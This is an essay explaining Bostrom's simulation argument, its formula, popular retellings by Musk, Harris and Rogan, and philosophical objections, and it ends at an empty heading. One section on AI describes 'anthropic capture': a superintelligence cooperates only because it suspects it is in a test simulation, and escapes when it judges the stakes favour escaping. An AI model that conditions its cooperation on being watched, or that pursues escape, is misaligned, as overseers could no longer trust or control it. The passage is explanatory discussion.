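# Nick Bostrom's simulation argument: what it concludes and how it has been retold

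## The 2003 argument and Bostrom's own view

The simulation argument is a piece of reasoning about the future of technology and about our own place in the world, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). Its conclusion is that at least one of three possibilities is true:

- (1) Almost no civilisation at our level ever reaches a *posthuman stage*, Bostrom's name for the stage at which a civilisation has most of the technology that physical law and its resources allow. (He also calls this technological maturity.)
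- (2) Almost no posthuman civilisation runs many *ancestor-simulations*, meaning computer simulations of its forebears, or of people like them, detailed enough that the simulated people are conscious.
- (3) Almost all people with experiences like ours live in such simulations.

The argument doesn't establish which of the three propositions is true. People often miss this, partly because (3) is much more striking than the other two, and partly because "simulation argument" sounds like an argument that we live in a simulation. Bostrom calls that claim the *simulation hypothesis*. He means literally that some advanced civilisation built a computer, and that our brains and everything we see exist because that computer is running certain programs. As he points out in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), one can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis. Someone might do so because they are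 convinced that civilisations like ours nearly always destroy themselves.

By Bostrom's own account, the idea came from combining two interests. His doctoral research dealt with self-locating belief, or what to believe about who, where or when you are when other observers might share your evidence. He had also been trying to work out what a technologically mature civilisation could do. For a couple of years he tried a rough version of the argument on colleagues during coffee breaks at conferences, and they found it mildly interesting and moved on. Then one evening, while he was a lecturer at Yale, he realised on a walk to the gym that he could make it rigorous, and he had the structure by the end of the workout. The first draft, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, is dated May 2001. The *Philosophical Quarterly* published the finished paper in April 2003.

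### Conscious computers and their cost

Bostrom takes one assumption from the philosophy of mind, *substrate-independence*. This is the idea that a computer running the right processes would have conscious experience, because consciousness doesn't require carbon-based neurons in a skull. He needs only a fairly weak version, that a computer reproducing the computational processes of a human brain in fine detail, for example down to individual synapses, would in fact be conscious. This doesn't have to be a necessary truth, or apply to every machine that behaves like a person or passes the Turing test. Bostrom calls the weak version "quite widely accepted", while granting that substrate-independence is not entirely uncontroversial. Anyone who rejects even the weak version can reject the argument as he states it.

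Bostrom then considers whether a posthuman civilisation would have enough computing power to run many such simulations. He gives two estimates of the power needed to simulate a single human brain. The first, about $10^{14}$ operations per second, comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who took the part of the retina that enhances contrast, whose function engineers had already reproduced, and scaled up its computing requirements to the whole brain. The second, $10^{16}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second, comes from multiplying the number of synapses by how often they fire. Bostrom estimates that a computer with the mass of a large planet, built on design principles that engineers already understand, could perform roughly $10^{42}$ operations per second.

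Bostrom thinks that simulating people's surroundings would take little computing power compared with simulating their brains. The simulators only have to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything odd. They can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant galaxies in highly compressed form, and fill in what an electron microscope shows when somebody looks. Computers are an exception, since their users can check the results, so a simulation may need to model them down to the level of single logic elements. If something does go wrong, the simulators can edit the memories of whoever noticed, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again.

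How large is the bill for all of human history? Footnote 10 of the online paper (footnote 9 in the journal's printing, which has the slightly different title *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003)) multiplies four numbers:

$$10^{11}\ \text{people} \times 50\ \text{years} \times (3 \times 10^{7})\ \text{seconds per year} \times (10^{14}\ \text{to}\ 10^{17})\ \text{operations per second}$$

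The printed answer, $10^{33}$ to $10^{36}$ operations, is too low by a factor of fifteen because of an arithmetic slip. The first three numbers multiply to $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ seconds of human life, so the total should be about $1.5 \times 10^{34}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{37}$. The 2001 draft contains the same slip and also a second one, a year of only 3 million seconds. Bostrom evidently corrected the year and left the rest unchanged.

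The slip does not weaken the argument. Bostrom wrote that a planet-sized computer could run one ancestor-simulation using less than a millionth of its power for one second. With the corrected figure and the highest estimate of the computation a brain requires, it would need about fifteen millionths. At that rate, one such computer could simulate all of human mental history a billion times in a little over four hours, and a posthuman civilisation might build many such computers. Bostrom had also allowed for errors of several orders of magnitude.

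The next step of the argument works only if the number of simulations is enormous, and the computing estimates are the paper's evidence that it would be. Bostrom understates their importance when he describes this part of the paper as philosophically unnecessary, something to give readers a reason to pay attention to the rest.

### The formula

Bostrom wants the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations, which he writes $f_{sim}$. He starts with three quantities:

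- $f_P$ is the fraction of human-level civilisations that survive to reach a posthuman stage.
- $N$ is the average number of ancestor-simulations that a posthuman civilisation runs.
- $H$ is the average number of people who have lived in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman.

For each human-level civilisation there are then, on average, $H$ people who lived in its original history and $f_P N H$ people who live in simulations. The simulated fraction is

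$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P N H}{f_P N H + H}$$

$H$ cancels, since each ancestor-simulation has as many people in it as an original history. (In 2011 Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki repaired a gap in this formula without changing the conclusion.) Bostrom then splits $N$ into two parts. $f_I$ is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, or that at least contain some individuals who are interested and have the means. $N_I$ is the average number of simulations that these interested civilisations run. So $N = f_I N_I$, and

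$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P f_I N_I}{f_P f_I N_I + 1}$$

The product $f_P f_I N_I$ is the number of simulated people for every unsimulated one. If $N_I$ is extremely large, the product is large too, unless $f_P$ or $f_I$ is small enough to offset this. So either $f_P$ is close to 0 (possibility 1), $f_I$ is close to 0 (possibility 2), or $f_{sim}$ is close to 1 (possibility 3).

A numerical example shows how close to zero one of the fractions must be for most people to be unsimulated. Suppose that only one civilisation in a thousand becomes posthuman ($f_P = 0.001$), that only one in a hundred of those is interested in ancestor-simulations ($f_I = 0.01$), and that each interested civilisation runs a billion of them ($N_I = 10^9$). Most people would call both reaching the posthuman stage and wanting to run simulations rare in this scenario. But the product of these three numbers is 10,000, so $f_{sim}$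 is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. Nearly everybody is simulated, even though only one civilisation in a hundred thousand ever runs a simulation. For there to be as many unsimulated people as simulated ones, $f_P$ times $f_I$ would have to fall to one in a billion, which means that at least one of the two fractions could be no higher than about 1 in 30,000. If the interested civilisations ran more than a billion simulations each, $f_P$ times $f_I$ would have to be even smaller.

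The everyday versions of (1) and (2) are therefore too weak. (1) requires nearly all civilisations everywhere to fail, not just that they "often blow themselves up". They don't have to fail soon or dramatically. The 2001 draft allows for a civilisation that stays near our level for a very long time before dying out, or one that collapses into primitive societies for good. Some catastrophes don't count, however. In *Nick Bostrom*, a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Bostrom pointed out that a superintelligent machine that killed us all might itself reach technological maturity, and then the question would be whether the machine ran simulations.

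Possibility (2) is just as demanding. Because simulations would take so few resources, Bostrom argues, it requires that virtually no posthuman civilisation contains even a few well-off individuals who want to run them and are free to do so. A shared moral objection to simulating people who suffer would not be enough unless societies could also enforce a ban. Bostrom is also unsure that posthumans would object, since we tend to think it good that the human race exists. Alternatively, nearly all posthumans might lose the desire to run simulations, perhaps because their science has nothing left to learn from simulating history and they can get pleasure more efficiently by stimulating the brain directly. Bostrom finds this kind of convergence conceivable, but thinks it would make posthuman societies very different from ours, where plenty of people would run an ancestor-simulation if they could.

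### From the fraction to your own case

$f_{sim}$ is a fact about a population. Even if it is 0.9999, something further has to connect it to what you should believe about yourself. The 2001 draft ran these together, putting the probability that you are simulated straight into the formula. In the published version Bostrom separates them and names the connecting step the *bland indifference principle*. If a fraction $x$ of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and nothing tells you which kind you are, then your credence that you are simulated (your degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1) should be $x$:

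$$Cr(SIM \mid f_{sim} = x) = x$$

The principle is easiest to apply when all the minds in question are exactly alike, with the same experiences and information. Simulated people would presumably differ from one another and from unsimulated people, as any two humans do, but Bostrom holds that the principle covers them too. He draws an analogy with genetics. Suppose that 30 per cent of people carry a certain sequence in their "junk DNA", that the sequence has no effect, and that nobody knows of any trait that goes along with it. If you haven't had your DNA tested, you should surely be 30 per cent confident that you carry it. Carriers have different minds and lives from non-carriers, but you know of no link between those differences and the sequence, so they don't help you work out which group you are in. Bostrom claims that the same reasoning applies to being simulated, as long as we have no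 information that would let us predict how simulated experience differs from unsimulated experience.

He adds an argument from betting. If everybody knew that almost all people are simulated and had to bet on whether they themselves were, almost everyone would win if they all followed the principle and bet "simulated", and almost everyone would lose if they all bet the other way. He also argues from continuity. If everybody were simulated, you could deduce that you were, so your credence ought to climb towards certainty as the fraction of people who are simulated rises through 98, 99 and 99.9 per cent. The continuity argument is more limited than the others because it gives little guidance on what to believe when the fraction is, say, 60 per cent, but it does apply to possibility (3), which concerns only the top end of the scale.

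Philosophers have good reason to be wary of indifference principles. The broad kind, on which you should give equal probability to any hypotheses that you can't choose between, leads to contradictions, because the answer depends on how you happen to divide up the options. Bostrom's principle is narrower. It applies to the question of which observer you are, given that the observers exist, and doesn't tell you how to spread your belief over theories about the world. (In particular, it doesn't tell you to give (1), (2) and (3) a third each.)

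A reader who knows the Doomsday argument may still be suspicious. Bostrom explains that argument with urns. One urn holds ten numbered balls and another holds a million. You draw a ball from one of them, without knowing which, and get number seven. You should now be almost certain that you have the ten-ball urn. The Doomsday argument treats your place in the order of human births as a draw of this kind. Roughly 100 billion people came before you. Suppose you start with a credence of 5 per cent that there will only ever be 200 billion humans, and 95 per cent that there will be 200 trillion. Your birth rank is a thousand times more probable on the smaller total, so by the ordinary rules of probability your credence in that total rises from 5 per cent to about 98 per cent. Most people feel that something must have gone wrong in this reasoning, and Bostrom himself calls the argument inconclusive.

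Relying on the same premise would count against the simulation argument, but Bostrom says it doesn't do so. The Doomsday argument requires you to reason as if you were a random sample from all the humans who will ever live, even though you already know that you live in the early twenty-first century. Under the bland indifference principle, you treat yourself as a typical member of a group only when you have no information about your place in it. This does seem to be a real difference, and it makes the principle the weaker assumption. But a principle that is weaker than a controversial premise can still be false, and it is fair to ask whether we really lack the relevant information.

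People also tend to mistake Bostrom's argument for an older one. Descartes imagined an evil demon who deceives him about the whole external world, and later philosophers replaced the demon with a scientist who keeps your brain in a vat. In *Why Make a Matrix?* (2005), written for a book about the *Matrix* films, Bostrom observes that such stories offer no positive reason to think that you are being deceived. At most they show that you can't completely rule it out, and you can still give it a negligible probability. His own argument assumes that things are as they seem and that science is reliable, then asks what science implies about the abilities of advanced civilisations, and from there reaches the three possibilities. In the FAQ, he says his aim is to tell us something about the world, whereas the sceptic wants to show that we know less about it than we thought.

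### What Bostrom himself believes

Bostrom has never argued that we are in a simulation, and the probabilities he has given for it are modest. In the 2003 paper he thought it sensible to spread one's credence "roughly evenly" over the three possibilities, which would put (3) at about a third. Two years later, in *Why Make a Matrix?*, he wrote that the probability might well be under 50 per cent and that "something like 20%" seemed quite reasonable. He gave the same figure to the *New York Times* columnist John Tierney, calling it a gut feeling. Tierney quoted it in *Our Lives, Controlled From Some Guy's Couch* (2007), where his own gut feeling was "maybe better than even". Bostrom was bluntest in *The Simulation Argument* (2009), a reply to the philosopher Anthony Brueckner, who he thought had misread him. He wrote, "I believe that we are probably not simulated."

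Since then he has become less willing to name a figure. In the 2020 interview he said that equal odds were not necessarily the best-supported choice, and that he tended to "punt" on the question. In the FAQ he gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" and declines to be more specific, partly because a number would suggest more precision than he has. It's hard to tell whether his opinion has changed in twenty years, since "substantial" could describe a probability of a third or a fifth. Both are far below the odds of billions to one that Elon Musk made famous.

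Bostrom reports that people who hear the argument often accept it and then tell him that it is *obvious* which possibility is true, but some pick (1), others (2) and others (3). He comments that "many if not all of these people are overconfident". He thinks we have no strong evidence for or against any of the three, so we should give each a non-negligible probability. This seems reasonable. To be sure of (3), for example, you would have to be sure that (2) is false, which would require firm views about what beings far more intelligent than us would want.

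Since at least one of the three propositions must be true, evidence against one tends to make the others more likely. Bostrom says that if we learned of a hazard that destroys practically every advanced civilisation, (1) would become more likely. If humanity came close to technological maturity with no clear danger in sight, (1) would become less likely, and (2) and (3) more so. In the 2003 paper, he argues that if we started running ancestor-simulations ourselves, we would have strong evidence against both (1) and (2), and would have to conclude that we are simulated too.

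Bostrom thinks that surprisingly little follows for how to live if (3) is true. We know almost nothing about the simulators' motives, so the best way to learn how they have set up our world is to study it as usual, by experiment and by extrapolating from the past. The simulators could, however, do things that physics would otherwise seem to exclude, such as switching the world off, giving people an afterlife in another simulation, or rewarding and punishing them for their conduct. In 2001, the economist Robin Hanson drew practical advice from thoughts like these, such as living more for today and being entertaining enough that the simulators keep you around. Bostrom replies that such considerations may be sound but carry little weight, and that others partly cancel them. He recommends brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep, and being kind to other people and animals.

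## How the argument became "we are in a simulation": Musk, Sam Harris and AI circles

### Musk's "one in billions"

The best-known version of the idea comes from Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla. On 1 June 2016, at the Code Conference, a technology-industry event in California, he gave what he called the strongest argument that we are probably in a simulation. The fact-checking site Snopes has the fullest wording. Musk said that forty years earlier the state of the art in video games was Pong, "two rectangles and a dot", and that now millions of people were playing photorealistic 3D games at once. He argued that if games keep improving at any rate, even a thousandth of the current one, they will be indistinguishable from reality in 10,000 years. They would run on any PC or set-top box, and there would probably be billions of those. He concluded that our chance of being in base reality,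 the level that isn't itself simulated, is "one in billions". The Washington Times (2016) reported that he added, "Tell me what's wrong with that argument."

A moment later, Musk said we should perhaps hope that we are in a simulation, because either we will create simulations indistinguishable from reality or "civilization will cease to exist", and "Those are the two options." The second option is a version of Bostrom's possibility (1), that almost no civilisation at our level becomes posthuman. Once Musk allows for it, his odds no longer follow, because the probability that we are in base reality can't be much lower than the probability that nearly every civilisation ends that way.

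The arithmetic is short. Let $q$ be your credence that (1) or (2) is true. To keep things simple, suppose that nobody is simulated if either is true, and that only one person in a billion is unsimulated if both are false. Then

$$Cr(\text{base reality}) = q \times 1 + (1 - q) \times 10^{-9}$$

If $q$ is 1 per cent, the first term is 0.01 and the second is negligible, so your credence in base reality should be about 1 per cent. That is ten million times one in a billion. To get down to Musk's figure, you would have to be about 99.9999999 per cent sure that (1) and (2) are both false. It's hard to see how anybody could be that sure about the fate and tastes of every advanced civilisation, and Musk in particular worries a good deal about whether ours will last. In October 2026 he still put a non-zero probability on AI becoming an existential threat to humanity, according to the Ukrainian news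 site InternetUA's *Без грошей і роботи* (2026). (An AI that destroyed us might go on to run simulations itself, so this worry doesn't translate directly into credence in (1). But it's not the outlook of someone who is certain to nine decimal places.)

Musk's two options leave out possibility (2), that almost no posthuman civilisation runs many ancestor-simulations. He has some reason to omit it, since his simulations are mass-market entertainment and it seems safe to predict that people will keep wanting better games. But players want convincing characters, and those don't have to be conscious. Bostrom himself suggests that simulators might render less important people with statistical shortcuts that produce no experience. An ancestor-simulation in Bostrom's sense requires conscious inhabitants, so a civilisation could have perfectly convincing games in every home without running any ancestor-simulations.

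Progress since Pong therefore matters less than it seems to. Better graphics are evidence that a computer can produce a realistic environment, but not that it can produce a mind. Bostrom uses them only to support the first point. People playing today's games are conscious, but their brains are outside the game, so the trend taken to its limit would lead to something like *The Matrix*, where real brains receive false input. Bostrom's argument is about people whose brains are part of the program. He assumes substrate-independence and then estimates how much computing power it would take to run brains.

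Musk also counts machines when he should count people. If each set-top box contained one conscious character, and there were about as many boxes as people who had ever lived outside them, simulated and unsimulated people would be equally common, and the odds of being in base reality would be one in two. For billions of boxes to make the odds one in billions, each box would have to contain about as many conscious people as have ever lived outside the simulations. Bostrom's formula includes this assumption because it counts complete ancestor-simulations.

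Musk's hope that we are simulated has some logic to it. If we were sure that posthumans would want to run simulations, so that (2) was false, then either we are simulated or nearly all civilisations fail to become posthuman. But being simulated wouldn't make our future safe. Bostrom points out that simulated civilisations could need a great deal of computing power once they start running simulations of their own, and that the simulators might end them at about that stage. He thinks that unless the computing power at the bottom level is infinite, most civilisations may be simulated ones that never run any genuine simulations.

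### Musk since 2016

Musk has repeated the argument for a decade, with very different numbers. On Joe Rogan's podcast in September 2018, he again offered two outcomes, indistinguishable games or the end of civilisation, and concluded, "Therefore, we are most likely in a simulation, because we exist." The news report *We're Probably Living in a Simulation, Elon Musk Says* gives context that makes this less odd. Musk had been saying that the universe is 13.8 billion years old, so other civilisations would have had plenty of time to develop the technology. That brings him closer to Bostrom, whose argument concerns civilisations in general, not just our descendants. But people in base reality exist too, and our survival so far doesn't show that civilisations usually last long enough to run simulations.

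In November 2025, Musk called the probability that we are in a simulation "pretty high" on the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath's podcast, as Outlook Business' *Elon Musk on Kamath’s WTF Podcast* reported. In the same conversation he said, more cautiously, that there was "some probability". In October 2026 he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that it was 50 per cent. *Elon Musk diz que há 50% de chance de vivermos em uma* (Rockweew, 2026) reported his explanation that a physicist at a dinner had said 0 per cent and a computer scientist 100 per cent, so perhaps he should go with 50. It's hard to know how seriously he meant this. Taken literally, it makes base reality about half a billion times more probable than he had said in 2016, and it puts him much nearer to Bostrom than to that earlier claim.

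Musk also told Isaacson that the simulators would cut short any boring simulation, so our existence means that ours is interesting, and the main thing is not to be boring. Robin Hanson had given similar advice in 2001. The inference is weak because people in a boring simulation that the simulators hadn't yet stopped could draw the same conclusion from their own existence. It also assumes that the simulators want entertainment. A historian who wanted to know how civilisations usually develop might find a dull simulation useful.

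Musk made the Pong argument again on 1 December 2026, in the first episode of *God Coded*, a podcast from the magazine *Tablet*. In Huxiu's edited Chinese translation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he speculates that the world outside our simulation may be very dull. He compares it to a film set, where thousands of people spend two years in front of green screens to produce two exciting hours. He suggests that if there are simulations within simulations, each might be a highlights reel of the level above. If each also has to be simpler than the one that contains it, the series might end in a universe of a single bit, either very good or very bad.

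He also suggested that dark matter might be a bug. A game designer can easily paint stars on the sky, but if the characters then build powerful telescopes, they may notice that the stars don't move as they should. This fits a remark he had posted in October, "Anomalies in the matrix are inevitable," which The News International's *Elon Musk’s cryptic matrix post has people questioning reality* (2026) reported. Bostrom holds nearly the opposite view, that anyone who could simulate conscious people could presumably also keep them from noticing anomalies. He attributes reported "glitches in the Matrix" to ordinary human failings such as illusion, misremembering and fraud. Dark matter is different, since astronomers have measured its apparent effects repeatedly and carefully, but Bostrom's point about simulators hiding anomalies still applies. We'd expect incomplete physics to leave an occasional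 observation unexplained, but it's not obvious that we'd expect extremely competent simulators to let us notice one.

### Sam Harris's three options

The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris introduced his readers to Bostrom's argument five years before the Code Conference, and he kept much more of it than Musk did. Harris (2011), in *Should We Be Mormons in the Matrix?*, arrives at three options of his own: consciousness is not a matter of computation, so nobody can simulate it; we never simulate it, perhaps because we destroy ourselves first; or "we stand a good chance of living in a simulation".

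Bostrom assumes substrate-independence before setting out his three possibilities, whereas Harris makes the denial of that assumption his first option. Logically this changes very little, since "if A, then B or C" is equivalent to "not-A, or B, or C". But it's arguably a better way to present the argument to the public, because it shows readers that they can reject the premise. Harris names the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the computer scientist David Gelernter as people who would. Penrose thinks that consciousness can't result from mere computation, while Gelernter thinks that it is computation but that there must be something special about biological neurons. Harris thinks both are in the minority among scientists.

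Harris's second option merges Bostrom's (1) and (2). "We never do simulate it" covers extinction, a ban, boredom and anything else that might stop our descendants. Bostrom separates dying out from losing interest because they imply very different futures, and he requires one or the other to be nearly universal among civilisations. Harris writes only about what *we* will do. If humanity alone gave up on simulations, his second option would be true, but neither (1) nor (2) would follow, and other civilisations might have filled the universe with simulated people.

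Harris's third option is weaker than Bostrom's (3), on which almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated, but the wording may suit Harris's version better. If his second option is false, it follows only that we simulate conscious people at some point, perhaps just once. A single ancestor-simulation would contain about as many people as the original history, so you would be about equally likely to be in either group. "A good chance" seems about right for that. "Almost certainly" requires the enormous numbers of simulations that Bostrom's computing estimates allow.

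Harris is less careful earlier in the essay. In setting out Bostrom's assumptions, he writes that our descendants "will likely do this", meaning build virtual worlds full of virtual people. Bostrom doesn't assume that they will, and (2) leaves that question open.

Harris's "own contribution" is the theological suggestion that the people of the future might build the truth of Mormonism into their simulated worlds "just for the hell of it", in which case Jesus really would return to judge the living and the dead. Harris calls this neither entirely serious nor entirely unserious. Bostrom had imagined something similar in a May 2003 article for the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, in which a simulator descended from a present-day Christian fundamentalist, and still true to the faith, rewards and punishes simulated people by Christian standards. In both cases the simulated believer turns out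 to be right. Bostrom reports that one lifelong atheist called the simulation argument the best argument for God's existence he had ever heard and immediately became an agnostic. Bostrom himself is more restrained, describing the simulators as natural beings who would be subject to the laws of their own world and not strictly omnipotent or omniscient.

Harris later had Bostrom on his podcast, *Making Sense*. The published description of episode 151, *Will We Destroy the Future?* (Harris, 2019), lists "whether we're living in a computer simulation" as a topic, next to the Doomsday argument, without giving either man's answer.

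### Joe Rogan's "fourth option"

Rogan, who had heard Musk's version in 2018, interviewed Bostrom on his show in September 2019. By Bostrom's account, the second half of the long conversation centered on one objection, which he calls Rogan's "notorious" fourth option. The objection is that simulated people may one day vastly outnumber unsimulated ones, but perhaps nobody has made any yet and we are among the people who live before that happens.

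Bostrom agrees that this is possible, but thinks it very improbable if simulated people will eventually far outnumber unsimulated ones. His betting argument applies here too. None of these people can tell which generation they belong to, and if they all bet that they came very early, almost all of them would lose.

Rogan's objection is very natural, but a simulated person in a simulated 2019 would also see no conscious simulations and could conclude that they lie ahead. You can rely on "nobody has made any yet" only if you already know that your 2019 is the original one. Being early also isn't really a fourth option, since (3) already allows for a few unsimulated people and Rogan is proposing that we are among them. To defend that, he would have to find a flaw in the bland indifference principle, which takes you from the fraction of people who are simulated to your own credence that you are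 simulated.

### Other retellings

Musk's figure was his own, but other people soon attributed something like it to Bostrom. In 2016, shortly after the Code Conference, a writer for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, described Musk's claim that we are living in a simulation and added that Bostrom "drew the same conclusion in 2003". In *Elon Musk*, a Gizmodo report on the same event, the writer instead attributed something like Bostrom's idea to Musk, crediting him with the prediction that future generations will simulate people who lived in the past. In the remarks Gizmodo printed, Musk talks about games and doesn't mention ancestors.

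Snopes printed the opening of Bostrom's paper, which ends with the claim that if we don't think we are in a simulation, we aren't entitled to believe that our descendants will run many simulations. The Snopes writer took Bostrom to mean that it is "more probable than not" that we are in one, but added the caveat "If we understand him correctly". The same article mentions a 2016 Bank of America brochure, meant to interest investors in virtual reality, that put the chance at 20 to 50 per cent. That range is closer to Bostrom's own estimates than Musk's odds are.

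People who know the subject well make the same slip. The wiki on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI, introduces the simulation argument as "an argument for the simulation hypothesis". Its summary also treats it as reasonable to assume that posthuman civilisations with enough computing power "would certainly run many" simulations, which rules out (2) from the start. A few lines later it correctly reports Bostrom's conclusion that at least one of several propositions must be true. The physicist Sean Carroll opened a 2020 podcast episode, *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*, by describing the argument as the idea that "it is more likely than not" that we are simulated. Bostrom then set out all three possibilities, and when Carroll asked whether he would say that we are probably in a simulation, he declined.

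Bostrom is partly responsible for the confusion. His *Times Higher Education Supplement* article appeared under the headline "Why the Probability that You Are Living in a Matrix is Quite High". Editors usually write headlines, but Bostrom kept this one when he put the article on his own website. He is much more careful in the text, where he writes that the argument "does not purport to demonstrate that you are in a simulation" and suggests dividing one's credence roughly evenly between the three possibilities. A one-third probability is arguably "quite high" for a hypothesis this strange, but a reader who saw only the headline would think Bostrom had picked (3).

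### What AI thinkers have done with it

Some people in the technology industry have treated the simulation as a practical problem. The *New Yorker* reported in 2016, in a passage that Snopes quotes, that two technology billionaires had secretly engaged scientists to work on breaking us out of the simulation. Bostrom compares attempts to hack the simulation to banging two rocks together in the hope of causing a nuclear explosion, which seems foolish because it has no chance of working and would be even more foolish if it did.

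Bostrom's own applications of the idea to AI need only uncertainty about the simulation hypothesis. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he describes "anthropic capture". A very capable AI might be unable to tell whether it is in the real world or in a simulation run to see how it behaves. If it thinks the simulators would reward cooperation and punish an escape attempt, it may cooperate even when it is in the real world and could escape. An AI would have better grounds than we do to suspect it is in a simulation, because developers routinely run AI systems in artificial test environments. But the effect depends on what the AI wants and what it believes about the simulators. A modest reward might satisfy an AI with limited goals. An AI that wants as many real-world resources as possible might ignore the simulated cases and act as if it were in the real world, where far more is at stake. And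 an AI that thought the simulators were just as likely to reward escape would have no reason to hold back.

Bostrom extended the idea in a 2024 manuscript, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. The "cosmic host" is his term for whatever beings have the most influence at the largest scale, and simulators are one candidate. He argues that we may have moral and self-interested reasons to build superintelligent AI that respects the norms of such beings, if they exist, as well as our own. In his FAQ he adds that thoughts about simulation may affect what a superintelligence chooses to do. This is an exception to his general view that the simulation hypothesis changes little about how we should act.

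Bostrom also asks, "What if one is Elon Musk?" An extremely famous or influential person might be astonished to be in that position, since the odds against it would seem to be a billion to one. Bostrom suggests that a simulation could help explain it. Simulators might be more interested in world-historical figures than in ordinary people, and might run partial simulations in which only a few key individuals are conscious. Famous people would then have a disproportionate share of all human experience, which would give them an extra reason to think they are simulated.

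He calls this sort of reasoning "murky", and the astonishment by itself proves little. Somebody has to be the most famous person alive, just as somebody has to win a lottery, and a lottery winner needn't doubt that the draw was real. A better version of the point relies on the number of simulated copies of each person. Suppose that simulators run one complete ancestor-simulation and a thousand partial ones in which Musk is the only conscious person. Then there are 1,001 simulated Musks for each original, but only one simulated copy of everybody else. On these assumptions, Musk should be almost certain that he is simulated, while the rest of us should be at 50 per cent. But if simulators run billions of complete simulations, everyone should already be almost certain, and Musk's fame adds almost nothing. So his fame matters only if complete simulations are rare and partial ones about celebrities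 are common, and we have no evidence about either.

Believing this would also be dangerous for a powerful person, because in those partial simulations nearly everyone around them has no inner life. On *God Coded*, Musk remarked that many people behave rather like non-player characters in a game, with very limited "dialogue trees", though he was talking about their conversation and not about whether they are conscious.

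## Objections to the reasoning: indifference, evidence and the simulators' motives

Some critics accept that the technology for ancestor-simulations is possible but still reject Bostrom's conclusion. Most of them think his reasoning is faulty. Others think advanced civilisations would have a good reason not to run ancestor-simulations, which would make possibility (2) true.

### Weatherson on the step to your own case

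In *Are You a Sim?*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson (2003) goes further than Bostrom in expecting simulated people to far outnumber unsimulated ones, but he denies that you should therefore think you are simulated. He rejects the bland indifference principle, the principle that your credence in being simulated should equal the fraction of people who are simulated.

Nobody could accept such a principle for every property. Few people like spaghetti westerns, but you may know perfectly well that you do. So suppose it covers only properties that you don't know whether you have. Weatherson has an ingenious counterexample to that version. You know that more than 90 per cent of people like you are simulated. You also know that last night you stubbed your toe while watching baseball, drinking vodka and thinking about the simulation argument in a rocking chair, which almost nobody else has ever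 done. Call anyone with that experience a C, and define a "suman" as anyone who is either an unsimulated C or a simulated non-C. Almost nobody is a C, so the fraction of people who are sumans is almost the same as the fraction who are simulated. The principle therefore tells you to be at least 90 per cent confident that you are simulated and at least 85 per cent confident that you are a suman. But anybody who is both is not a C, so

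$$Cr(\text{not } C) \geq 0.90 + 0.85 - 1 = 0.75$$

You would have to be at least 75 per cent confident that last night's accident never happened, although you know that it did.

One could reply that the toe is relevant to whether you are a suman but not to whether you are simulated, but Weatherson asks how we know that. He thinks Bostrom needs a positive reason to believe that simulated people are just as likely as unsimulated people to have your experiences. It isn't enough that we have no reason to think they are more or less likely. He adds that your evidence may include more than your experiences. On some theories of knowledge, seeing a dagger and hallucinating one give you different evidence even if they feel the same, so you might already know from ordinary perception that you aren't simulated.

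Bostrom replied in 2005 that Weatherson had misread the principle, given no sound argument against the correct reading, and never addressed the arguments for it. But they agree that the principle can apply only to what you believe before you consider relevant evidence.

Bostrom's own analogy of junk DNA is a good test of who is right. You could define a suman-like property for DNA too, by grouping carriers of the sequence with people who have stubbed their toes. Nobody would think this entitled you to be confident that you lack a sequence which 90 per cent of people carry. But in that example we are told that the sequence has no effect, whereas nobody has compared simulated people with unsimulated ones. Weatherson has found a real gap, though it would be surprising if it let you ignore the proportions altogether. He concludes only that it is *permissible* to be very confident that you are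 human even if you know that most people like you are simulated. In a 2004 blog post, *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, he called his paper a "refutation", which seems too strong.

### A flaw in the formula

Weatherson left the formula for $f_{sim}$ alone. Bostrom himself, with the mathematician Marcin Kulczycki, later reported that it was wrong. The problem that Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, describe is easy to see with small numbers. Suppose that only two civilisations ever exist. One dies out after 1,000 people have lived in it. The other becomes posthuman after only 10 people have lived in it, and runs 10 simulations of its history. Half of all civilisations become posthuman and $N$ is 10, so the formula gives

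$$f_{sim} = \frac{0.5 \times 10}{0.5 \times 10 + 1} = \frac{5}{6} \approx 83\%$$

Counting the people gives 100 simulated and 1,010 unsimulated, so the true proportion of simulated people is 100/1,110, or about 9 per cent. Bostrom had cancelled $H$, the number of people in a civilisation's original history, as if it were the same on average for civilisations that run simulations and for those that don't.

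One repair is to assume that these averages don't differ by an astronomical factor. Bostrom and Kulczycki show that limiting the factor to one million is enough, given the huge number of simulations they expect. If civilisations that run simulations typically have 100 billion people beforehand, those that don't would need more than 100 million billion people each to exceed that limit. At a steady population of 20 billion, reaching that total would take about 100 million years, which seems ample time to go extinct or become posthuman.

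This repair relies more heavily on the computing estimates. Take the earlier example, in which one civilisation in 100,000 runs a billion simulations and simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones by 10,000 to one. If the other civilisations had a million times as many people, there would be 100 unsimulated people for every simulated one. For simulated people to outnumber unsimulated ones by ten to one, each simulating civilisation would have to run a trillion simulations. Bostrom's estimate implies that a planet-sized computer could do this in less than twelve days. Even with the slip in his arithmetic corrected and his highest figure for the brain, it would take about six months.

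The other repair counts only people whose place in history resembles ours. It ranks everybody in a history by how close their birth was to the creation of the first one-megahertz processor, and counts only the person ranked one billionth. A history can contain at most one such person, however long it lasts, so a vast population in a civilisation that never runs simulations no longer matters. This works only if we have no other information that marks us out as unsimulated. The logician R. Dustin Wehr (2017) found what he calls serious errors in both repairs when he tried to formalise them. He corrected the errors, but thinks the resulting arguments are much less impressive than they first appeared.

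### Selective scepticism

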